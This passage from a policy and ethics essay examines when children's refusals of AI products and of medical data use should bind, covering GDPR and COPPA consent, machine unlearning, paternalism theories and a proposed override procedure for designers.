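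The uses also differ in whether they benefit the girl. Her own doctors may need an accurate log of the drugs she received, which is a good reason to keep one without asking. Training a commercial model doesn't benefit her and resembles the research blood draw, where a child's objection is final. Since she can't object at three, her parents' consent should be provisional.

Honouring a refusal depends on good record-keeping. De Masi and colleagues point out that hospital systems are often fragmented, with no standard way to trace data across documentation, training and quality review. If one copy of the data went to the simulation centre and another to a software supplier, the hospital must be able to trace both to honour the refusal.

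### Consent ages and the right to erase

Data protection law gives children some control over their data, but less over a school's or hospital's systems than they might expect. Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies when a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent to process her data. She can consent for herself at 16, though countries may set a lower age, down to 13. Germany has kept 16, France chose 15, and Britain, which retained the regulation after leaving the EU, uses 13. For younger children, a parent must give or authorise consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent did.

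A state school or public hospital usually relies on a legal ground other than consent, such as carrying out a public task, so article 8 gives neither the pupil nor the three-year-old a veto. Either child may have a right to object on grounds relating to their own situation, but the institution can continue if it shows compelling reasons.

Article 17, the right to erasure, is more useful because it does not depend on whether the child could refuse at the time. A person can have her data erased if, for example, the organisation no longer needs it, or if she withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for processing it. She can also have data erased if online services collected it from her as a child with consent under article 8. According to the regulation's preamble, someone who consented as a child may not have understood the risks, and can still use the right as an adult.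 The right has exceptions for legal duties, public health, some research and legal claims. A hospital could therefore refuse to delete a treatment record, but would find it much harder to justify keeping footage for a software supplier.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers commercial online services that target children under 13 or know they are collecting such a child's data. It does not generally reach a hospital's own cameras. The Federal Trade Commission amended the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The main ones here are:

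- A company needs a parent's separate consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission stated that disclosing data to train AI is not integral.
- Personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints and facial templates.
- Companies must have a written retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely.

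COPPA lets parents have a child's data deleted, but the child can't demand it herself, and the rule gives her no new right when she turns 18. Under long-standing Federal Trade Commission guidance, a school can also consent for parents when a company uses the data only for education, so the company may never ask her family.

A pupil in California has better protection against AI being trained on her data. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which sponsored the bill, explains in *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026) that education technology companies may not use identifiable student data to train generative AI. She does not have to refuse, and she or her parents can enforce the law directly. Direct enforcement should help, because the sponsor counts only one public enforcement action in the ten years that the state's earlier school privacy law has applied.

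### What stays in a trained model

Training adjusts a model's parameters, which may number in the billions, in small steps that improve its performance on the training examples. The recording of the three-year-old slightly changes many parameters, and thousands of other recordings change the same ones. The finished model therefore contains no separate file of her that an engineer can find and remove, and deleting the hospital's video leaves the parameters unchanged.

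Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, conclude that consent to training can't be meaningfully withdrawn. A person gives it at one moment, but a company would have to retrain the model to reverse it, which is slow and expensive and may still leave residual effects. Retraining from scratch without the recording removes its direct influence. Some influence could remain if the company starts from the old model's parameters instead, or trains the new model on the old one's output.

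Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a training example's influence from a model. Exact unlearning has to produce a model from the same probability distribution as models trained in the same way on every recording except the girl's. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data can give different models.

Retraining from scratch satisfies this definition, and a company can reduce the work by planning ahead. Suppose it divides 10,000 recordings into 20 groups of 500, trains a separate small model on each group and combines the models' outputs by majority vote. If one family withdraws, the company retrains only one model, about 5% of the work. But if 30 families withdraw at once and their recordings are scattered at random, about 16 of the 20 models need retraining, so most of the saving disappears. Each model also learns from only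 500 recordings, which may make the system less accurate.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead, for example by training it to do worse on the examples it should forget. This costs far less but is hard to verify. A model may stop producing a fact when asked directly but still produce it when someone rewords the question or trains the model further. A company that uses such a method should tell the family that it has reduced the recording's influence, not that it has erased the recording.

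The recording's remaining influence matters more in some models than in others. A model that only labels procedures, such as "chest compressions started", can't easily reveal the girl's face, and her recording may have barely changed its accuracy. A model that generates video or speech might reproduce something recognisable. She might also object to a company profiting from a traumatic hour of her childhood, however little the model retains.

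Regulators can order a company to discard a model. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. That penalty suits unlawful collection, but destroying a useful medical system because one of 10,000 families had changed its mind would be excessive, so a hospital needs to get permission before training begins.

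### Asking again at 18

De Masi and colleagues imagine the three-year-old at 18, discovering that companies have trained commercial AI on her resuscitation and that she never had a way to object. Her parents may have agreed on her behalf, but they lose the authority to do so when she turns 18. American research officials apply similar reasoning to studies that still use identifiable data when a participant comes of age. The researchers then need the participant's own consent, unless a review board waives it.

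There are good reasons not to contact everybody, though. She may not know that she nearly died, and could learn it from an email. The hospital would have to keep her contact details up to date for 15 years, which means holding more data about her in order to ask about the data it has. And if every school app and clinic wrote to her in the week of her birthday, she would probably delete the messages unread. What an institution does should depend on what it still holds:

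| What remains when she turns 18 | What the institution should do | If she doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable recording still used for teaching or AI training | Ask her afresh about each use | Stop using it and delete it |
| A recording kept only as part of her medical record | Explain it when she asks for her records or takes over her own care | Keep it no longer than the law requires |
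| A model trained on a recording that no longer exists | Publish what the model learned from, and answer her if she asks | Retire the model on its normal schedule |
| Conversations with a school's AI tutor | Delete them when she leaves the school, without asking | – |

Waiting until she is 18 to use the recording would be most respectful, but footage from 2026 may be useless for training by 2041. If a hospital trains on it sooner with her parents' permission, it could group the recordings by the year each child turns 18 and train a separate small model on each group. Each year's refusals would then fall in one group, and the hospital would have to retrain only that group's model. Grouping children by age might make the models less accurate, so the hospital would need to test this first.

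A child should not have to wait until she is 18 to refuse the use of hospital footage of her. A 12-year-old who learns from her parents about the footage may understand enough to decide she doesn't want strangers watching it, and refusing would not harm her medically. The hospital should stop using it for teaching and further training when she asks, even if her parents still agree to its use.

If the hospital does write to her at 18, it should say in the first message only that it holds a recording from her childhood care, that she can decide what happens to the recording, and that she can talk to a nurse or doctor before learning any details. It should never attach the video.

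## When a designer may override a child's refusal

Designers have to distinguish in advance between refusals that are safe to honour and those that could endanger the child, because software answers within seconds, too fast to consult an ethics committee. A 12-year-old loses nothing if a hospital agrees to stop using footage of her, but keeping a suicidal 15-year-old's secret because she asked a chatbot to do so may lead to her death.

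### The eight cases compared

| Case | What the child refuses | What it costs her if adults obey | Who gains from an override | Who decides | Whether she can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research that cannot help her | A blood draw | Nothing medically | Other children and the researchers | The researcher, under an ethics committee's rules | She rarely needs to, since her no normally ends it |
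| Medical treatment | Blood, chemotherapy or hospital care | Possibly her life | The patient | A judge, or in England sometimes a parent | Yes, though doctors may have treated her by then |
| A hospital's consent chatbot | Spinal surgery, or more talk about it | Perhaps a worsening spine; nothing if only the chatbot stops | The child, if surgery helps | Parents and clinicians | Through a clinician, or a court in a serious dispute |
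| A toy or companion | More conversation | Usually nothing | The company | The company's software | No, but she can switch it off |
| Romantic role-play | Flirting | Nothing | The company | The company's software | Only by reporting the character |
| A suicidal crisis | Telling her mother | Possibly her life | The child, if home is safe | The company's reviewers | OpenAI's help articles describe no way |
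| Age checks and parental controls | The teenage version and a time limit | Little at 17, more at 13 | The child, if the limits protect her; her parents; the company, which avoids blame | The company and her mother | She can unlink her mother but not leave the teenage version |
| AI at school or in hospital | Using a tool, or appearing in training footage | Little, if she gets an equal alternative | The institution, its suppliers, perhaps other patients | The school or hospital, sometimes with a parent | Usually only through a parent |

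In most of these cases, the child loses little or nothing if adults honour her refusal. The main exceptions are medical treatment and suicidal crises.

Children are also most able to appeal when adults have the strongest reasons to override them. A judge who orders chemotherapy for a child who has refused it gains nothing and has to give reasons that a higher court can reject. But a company may earn money by keeping a child talking, and the child can complain only to the company.

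### Soft paternalism and the open future

In *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg (1971) noted that when parents tell children what to eat and when to sleep, they can be expected to justify it by saying they know best. But he warned that children never learn to act as responsible adults if they are treated as children for too long.

Joel Feinberg's theory mostly concerned adults and the criminal law. He rejected hard paternalism, which protects competent people even from fully voluntary choices, as a reason for criminal laws. Soft paternalism, which he accepted, allows interference when a harmful choice is not voluntary enough, perhaps because someone is threatened, mistaken or too emotional to think clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines soft paternalism more strictly, as interfering only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. In an example that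 goes back to John Stuart Mill, a passer-by may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge, but only long enough to make sure he knows about the danger.

Feinberg demanded a more voluntary choice when the possible harm was larger or harder to reverse, much as Buchanan and Brock demanded greater capacity. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson argues that Feinberg was wrong to rule out hard paternalism altogether, because a slight enough restriction can be worth imposing for a large enough benefit. Requiring drivers to wear seat belts, for example, restricts their lives far less than dictating their religion.

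Soft paternalism lets a designer question a child's refusal only to find out what she wants. If a girl says goodbye during a pretend game about a dragon, the designer may have the toy ask once whether she or the dragon is saying it. The toy may not ask again after she answers, because the designer would then be trying to change her mind.

In a 1980 essay, Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". In his view, adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she is old enough to use them, but can violate those rights before then. For example, anyone who cut off a two-month-old's legs would violate her future right to walk down a street, even though she can't walk yet.

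In AI products, a child's right to an open future can support either overriding or obeying a refusal. It favours overriding a suicidal teenager, because keeping her alive preserves all her later choices, but it also favours obeying her when she wants her chats deleted, because that preserves her choice about who reads them. Millum argues in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that the right can't settle such questions by itself. Feinberg sometimes wrote as if adults must leave a child as many options as possible, which is implausible, since an hour at the piano is an hour not spent learning to swim. If adults need to protect only the important options, they need another reason for deciding which ones are important. Millum concludes in *No right to an open future* that the child's interests can provide that reason. An appeal to the child's future could justify almost anything,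 so a designer who wants to override a refusal should name the interest at stake, such as the child's health or privacy.

### Whether childhood itself gives adults authority

Schapiro, in *Childhood and Personhood*, asks why adults may overrule children when they may not overrule another adult who chooses badly. She answers that a child's choices are not yet fully the child's own. She compares childhood with severe depression, which can make a person no longer herself. If a depressed friend decides to quit a job she normally loves, others may doubt that the decision is really hers. A child's decisions raise a similar doubt because the child is not yet herself.

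On this view, a child's opinion has "consultative" force, so adults must take it into account but keep the final say. Schapiro's example is a father who lets his two-year-old choose her pyjamas but will step in if she picks thin ones on a cold night.

Adults must earn the authority to override a child's refusal by protecting her interests, helping her become able to govern herself, and acting, as far as possible, on principles she could later adopt as her own. A father can appeal to the principle that people should dress for the weather. A toy company that keeps a child talking because longer sessions please its investors would find its reason harder to defend, since nobody would want her to grow up with that principle.

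Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, replies that many adults, including people in a midlife crisis, are also still searching for themselves, and strangers may not parent them. He thinks a parent's permission comes from the relationship. Parents are committed to a child for years and help to shape the person she becomes, so they can sometimes push her towards things she will later recognise as her own. He pressed his seven-year-old daughter to keep working on a book they had started together, and she was soon pressing him to continue. Grandparents and coaches may have a weaker version of this permission, but strangers don't.

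### Best interests and serious harm

The best-interests standard, roughly as Buchanan and Brock defined it, requires whoever decides for a child to choose the option that does her the most good. The paediatrician and bioethicist Douglas Diekema objects that nobody holds parents to this standard. In *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004), he observes that he takes his own children in the car to fetch his morning coffee, which exposes them to a small risk for no benefit to them. Some defenders reply that the standard requires only a wise choice among reasonable options, but Diekema thinks that is a different standard.

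Diekema proposes that the state should overrule parents only when their decision puts a child at significant risk of serious harm. Even such a risk is not sufficient to overrule them. Colin Newmark, a boy in Delaware, had a cancer that was certain to kill him without treatment. Chemotherapy gave him less than a 40% chance of survival. His parents, who were Christian Scientists, refused it, and the state's Supreme Court let their refusal stand because the treatment was dangerous and would probably fail.

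Taylor (2023), in *The harm threshold and Mill's harm principle*, objects that such a high threshold seems incompatible with the state's role in protecting children's well-being. According to *Limits on Parental Discretion in Medical Decision-Making* (2024), much of the conflict between such standards is superficial, because they often lead to the same advice or address different problems.

In *Between Patient, Parent and Provider*, Salter (2026) separates who should decide, how that person should decide, and when somebody else should intervene. Parents are guided by the child's interests, while outsiders use the harm threshold to judge when to step in. A designer can likewise use children's best interests to choose the default settings and the harm threshold to decide when to override a particular child's refusal. A time limit might be a good default for most ten-year-olds but not important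 enough to force on a 16-year-old who objects.

Diekema wrote about courts overruling parents, so his threshold needs adapting before a company can use it to overrule a child. A child usually knows less than her parents, which is a reason to intervene sooner. But a company is much less impartial than a court and knows less about the family. These weaknesses should count for more than the child's lack of knowledge, because the company can usually pass the decision to somebody better placed to make it.

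### Protection that crowds out participation

Other critics think adults already protect children too readily and listen to them too little. In *Children's Digital Rights Need More Than a False Promise of Safety* (Amnesty International, 2026), Dittmer, Candia and Dhman blame a "paternalistic attitude" for reducing children's digital rights to the prevention of harm. When a group of states launched a child-protection coalition at a United Nations meeting on AI in July, children appeared only in a brief recorded video. Dittmer and colleagues argue that social media bans deprive teenagers of community, information and activism, while leaving the harmful designs in place for everyone who gets past the ban.

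They also support protecting children, and want governments to ban manipulative design and companies to involve children in designing products. Their useful point about refusals is that children should help write the rules under which adults may override them. This wouldn't make a rule acceptable to every child it later covers. They quote Mark Igathe, a Kenyan school student, who wrote that nobody should have to choose between safety and having a voice. In a suicidal crisis, a company may still have to act against what a teenager says, but it can let other teenagers influence the rule beforehand and let her challenge the decision afterwards.

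### How the theories divide over J's refusal of blood

J was five months short of 18 when an English judge upheld his refusal of blood during kidney surgery. A soft paternalist would ask whether his choice was voluntary enough, and would apply a very strict standard because death is irreversible. But J had listened to his surgeons, and the judge found him competent and free of his parents' influence. This suggests that a soft paternalist would respect his refusal even if he bled to death.

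The right to an open future supports the opposite conclusion. If doctors kept J alive until he was 18, he could then refuse blood for the rest of his life, which was roughly Lord Justice Nolan's view in the anorexia case. Under Schapiro's theory, J's opinion would be only advisory if he still counted as a child, but she does not say exactly when childhood ends. A judge applying the best-interests standard would have to weigh a longer life against J's belief that a transfusion would leave him feeling violated. Mr Justice Cobb found the two extremely closely balanced.

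Under the harm threshold, whether doctors could overrule J would depend on when they applied it. Before the operation his risk was very small, so they had no reason to overrule him. If he had started to bleed heavily, he would have been about to die, and blood would probably have saved him. Diekema treats a life-saving transfusion as a clear case for overruling parents. If the same rule applied to J, the hospital could respect his refusal on the ward and then ignore it in the operating theatre, when he could no longer object. This is a good reason to tell a teenager before an emergency exactly when a promise to obey him will stop applying.

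These theories agree that a toy should let a nine-year-old leave when she says she has to go. She is in no danger, leaving does not close off any important opportunity, and a company that wants her attention is not protecting her by keeping her there. Designers can therefore let children leave without first deciding which theory is right.

### Why most refusals of AI should bind

A child who says goodbye to a toy, rejects a flirting character or won't let a company train on her messages is much like the eight-year-old who refuses the research blood draw. She loses nothing by refusing and owes the company nothing, so the company should treat her refusal as binding without testing her capacity to decide.

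The case for letting a child stop is even stronger with a product than in research. A study may help other children, and an independent committee has usually approved it, whereas keeping a child playing with a toy for another ten minutes may only increase the company's sales. Neugnot-Cerioli describes a workshop at which industry teams, child-safety groups and academics agreed that AI should not use language or designs that discourage under-18s from leaving.

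A refusal that could lead to death or serious injury is closer to a refusal of treatment, so adults may sometimes override it. But the comparison does not justify keeping a distressed child in a chat, because talking to a chatbot is not a proven treatment.

**Some AI use benefits children.** 5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI* reports a survey of 1,128 children aged 10 to 17 in 49 countries. When asked what they liked about AI, 57% chose that it helped them learn and 17% that it helped them feel supported or heard. One in ten used it to find help when they felt unsafe, scared or uncomfortable. The respondents may not be typical, but a child who refuses a good tutor or source of advice can miss out on learning or support.

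A child who refuses an activity can usually make up what she missed by returning the next day. Many harmless refusals can still add up to a real loss, which an adult who knows the child should deal with. If a 12-year-old leaves his AI maths tutor after five minutes every night, he may eventually fail the subject, but his father or teacher can insist that he practise. The tutor could mention once that two problems remain and then let him go.

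**A company does not have a doctor's or a court's authority to override a child's refusal.** On Schroeder's theory, it also lacks the relationship that lets a parent push a child. Some teenagers talk to a companion app every day, and it may influence them more than their grandparents do, but influence does not create that relationship without commitment to the child. Character.AI, for instance, gave minors less than four weeks' notice before it ended open-ended chat for them.

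A stranger may pull a child out of the path of a car without having any relationship with her, but this gives him no right to decide her bedtime afterwards. A company's permission to override a child's refusal should be similarly brief. It may act to prevent grave harm when nobody better placed can act in time, and should then hand over to a parent, doctor or counsellor. Participants in Neugnot-Cerioli's workshop likewise wanted disclosures of self-harm to lead to human support rather than greater reliance on the AI.

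**A product can't verify who is speaking.** The person typing may be the child's brother, her father or an adult whose account lists the wrong age. This matters less if the product honours harmless refusals no matter who makes them. If a user of any age says "stop flirting", the flirting should stop. The company needs better evidence when somebody asks it to remove a protection, because a brother who types "turn the filter off" could expose his sister to content she never asked for.

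Uncertainty about who is typing is most dangerous when someone other than the child makes the refusal. An abusive father could pick up his daughter's phone and type that she was joking and that nobody should call. The company should therefore weigh what she wrote earlier and not let the latest message cancel it automatically.

Overriding a child's refusal has a downside even when it is justified. Gheaus points out that small children have desires and plans too, and that legitimate paternalism makes others more likely to frustrate those desires and plans. This is a reason for designers to choose the mildest step that works.

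### A procedure for designers

The following procedure is a synthesis of the eight cases, not an existing standard.

1. **Detect the refusal.** Look for silence, leaving and changes of subject as well as the word "no". If a message may be a refusal, treat it as one unless obeying it could be dangerous.
2. **Identify what the child is refusing.** One message may contain several refusals, and each needs its own answer.
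3. **Comply if stopping is safe.** Do it at once, without asking for a reason, and save the refusal so that she doesn't have to repeat it.
4. **Otherwise apply a published threshold.** A trained person should decide whether the danger meets it. Software can flag the case.
5. **Take the least intrusive step that is likely to work.** A counsellor whom the child agrees to talk to is better than an alert she has refused, if the counsellor can reach her in time.
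6. **Tell the child.** Explain what the company did, why, and who now knows, unless telling her would put her in more danger.
7. **Allow a review.** Someone who did not make the decision should examine it. In an emergency this may have to happen afterwards.

A teenager who rejects a content filter needs different treatment at the second step, because she is asking the company to supply something. The company can decline to write a gory scene without doing anything to her. Such limits should be based on children's best interests and loosen with age, but they don't have to meet an emergency threshold each time someone objects. Reading her messages, contacting her parents or continuing after she says stop are actions against her and need a stronger justification.

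For the threshold, a company could adapt the eight conditions that Diekema set for courts overruling parents:

| Diekema's condition | A version for a company overriding a child |
|---|---|
| The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm | Obeying her would leave her at significant risk of death, serious injury or abuse |
| The harm is imminent | It could happen before somebody who knows her is likely to step in |
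| The intervention is necessary | Doing as she asks probably won't prevent the harm |
| The intervention works | Experts have good grounds to think this step will protect her |
| It does more good than harm | Contacting this person is unlikely to put her in comparable danger |
| No milder option would work | She has declined the milder steps or can't use them in time |
| The rule applies to all similar cases | The company would do the same for every child, whether or not she pays |
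| Most parents would find it reasonable | Parents and teenagers who read the rule beforehand would accept it |

All eight of Diekema's conditions should hold. A company must also not profit from the override, a condition Diekema had no reason to include for a court. This would rule out a "safety check" that restarts the conversation or offers a paid plan.

The definition of "significant" must include a minimum probability as well as a description of the harm. Otherwise a company could argue, as the English court did about blood transfusions, that even a remote chance is enough if the outcome would be terrible. The company can't calculate the exact probability for each child, but it can describe in advance the kinds of evidence that count, such as a plan for tonight or a recent collapse.

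The fourth condition is also demanding. A company that relies on parental alerts should publish how often they are right, which OpenAI has not yet done. Until the company has good data, an alert is easier to justify when a parent is nearby and can do something specific, such as take the child to hospital.

Review is of little use if a child can't find it. Zhao recommends making help-seeking visible, voluntary and adjustable by young people, and the children in the 5Rights consultation asked for simple ways to report concerns and reach a human. A button under the message announcing an override would let a child do both. The company should also publish how many overrides its reviewers later judged wrong.

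### "Stop asking what I eat, and don't tell my mum"

Suppose a general chatbot has asked a 15-year-old about her meals several times. She replies that she wants the questions to stop and wants the company to keep something from her mother.

The company should grant the first request immediately. Questions about lunch don't treat an eating disorder, and if she has one, daily questions from software might make her think about food even more. She may also just be using the app for recipes and find the questions annoying. The saved setting should record only that the chatbot must not bring up her eating. It should not include the words "possible eating disorder", which are a guess about her health that another company might one day buy.

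The company shouldn't keep asking the girl, on her mother's behalf, what she ate. Her mother may still ask, because she can see whether her daughter leaves her dinner and will still be there next year if the question causes a row.

The second request depends on what the girl has already written:

| What she wrote earlier | What happens to the questions | Whom the company contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Only recipes and homework | They stop | Nobody |
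| She skips lunch and hates how she looks | They stop after one offer to connect her with a person | Nobody, unless she accepts |
| She has barely eaten for days and fainted this morning | They stop, apart from one about whether she is safe now | A reviewer, who alerts her linked mother if the threshold is met |
| The same, and her mother keeps food from her | They stop, apart from the question about safety | A crisis counsellor or child protection service |

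The chatbot could tell the girl who skips lunch, "Okay, I'll stop asking about food. If you ever want to talk to a person about it, here's how." It should also tell her accurately when the company might contact her mother. OpenAI has sent alerts about eating disorders since September 2026, so ChatGPT could not truthfully say that only a risk of suicide would lead to one.

Tone also matters. At Neugnot-Cerioli's workshop, participants compared two AI replies to a teenager who had argued with a jealous friend. Both gave the same practical advice, but in one the AI claimed to have been through similar jealousy and asked her to report back on what the friend said next. Participants consistently judged this more intimate reply riskier. Telling the girl who skips lunch "I'm here for you, tell me what you managed today" would repeat, in a warm tone, the question she has just refused to answer.

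Someone who applies a strict best-interests standard might alert her mother at this stage, because early treatment could spare the girl a serious illness. The harm threshold requires imminent danger, so under it the alert would have to wait. That is a real weakness here, because an eating disorder can do a great deal of damage before it looks like an emergency. In *Re W*, the court ordered treatment for a girl once she risked irreversible harm, but by then she had been losing weight for about three years.

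Waiting to alert anyone still seems right when a chatbot has only a girl's few remarks about lunch to go on. Many teenagers skip meals or dislike their bodies without being ill, and an alert might teach her to hide both from everyone. The company can keep the offer of a counsellor easy to find and let her name an aunt or school nurse she would accept. If her later messages show that she is losing weight or feeling faint, a reviewer should consider all her messages together instead of waiting for one dramatic sentence.

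The girl who fainted is different because she may need medical care today if she has eaten almost nothing for days, and a parent can take her to get it. The chatbot should first urge her to call emergency services or go to an adult nearby. If she won't, and home appears safe, the reviewer can tell her mother that the girl fainted after hardly eating and should see a doctor today. The alert should leave out the girl's messages about how she looks, which her mother doesn't need. The company should then tell the girl what it sent and how to ask for a review.

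Suppose the review finds that she was fasting for Ramadan, briefly felt dizzy on the stairs, and exaggerated both to a chatbot that kept asking about lunch. The alert puzzles her mother, who was fasting too. The company should still not ask the girl what she eats, but it should tell them both that it made a mistake, delete the record of a possible eating disorder, and correct whatever led the reviewer to misread her messages.
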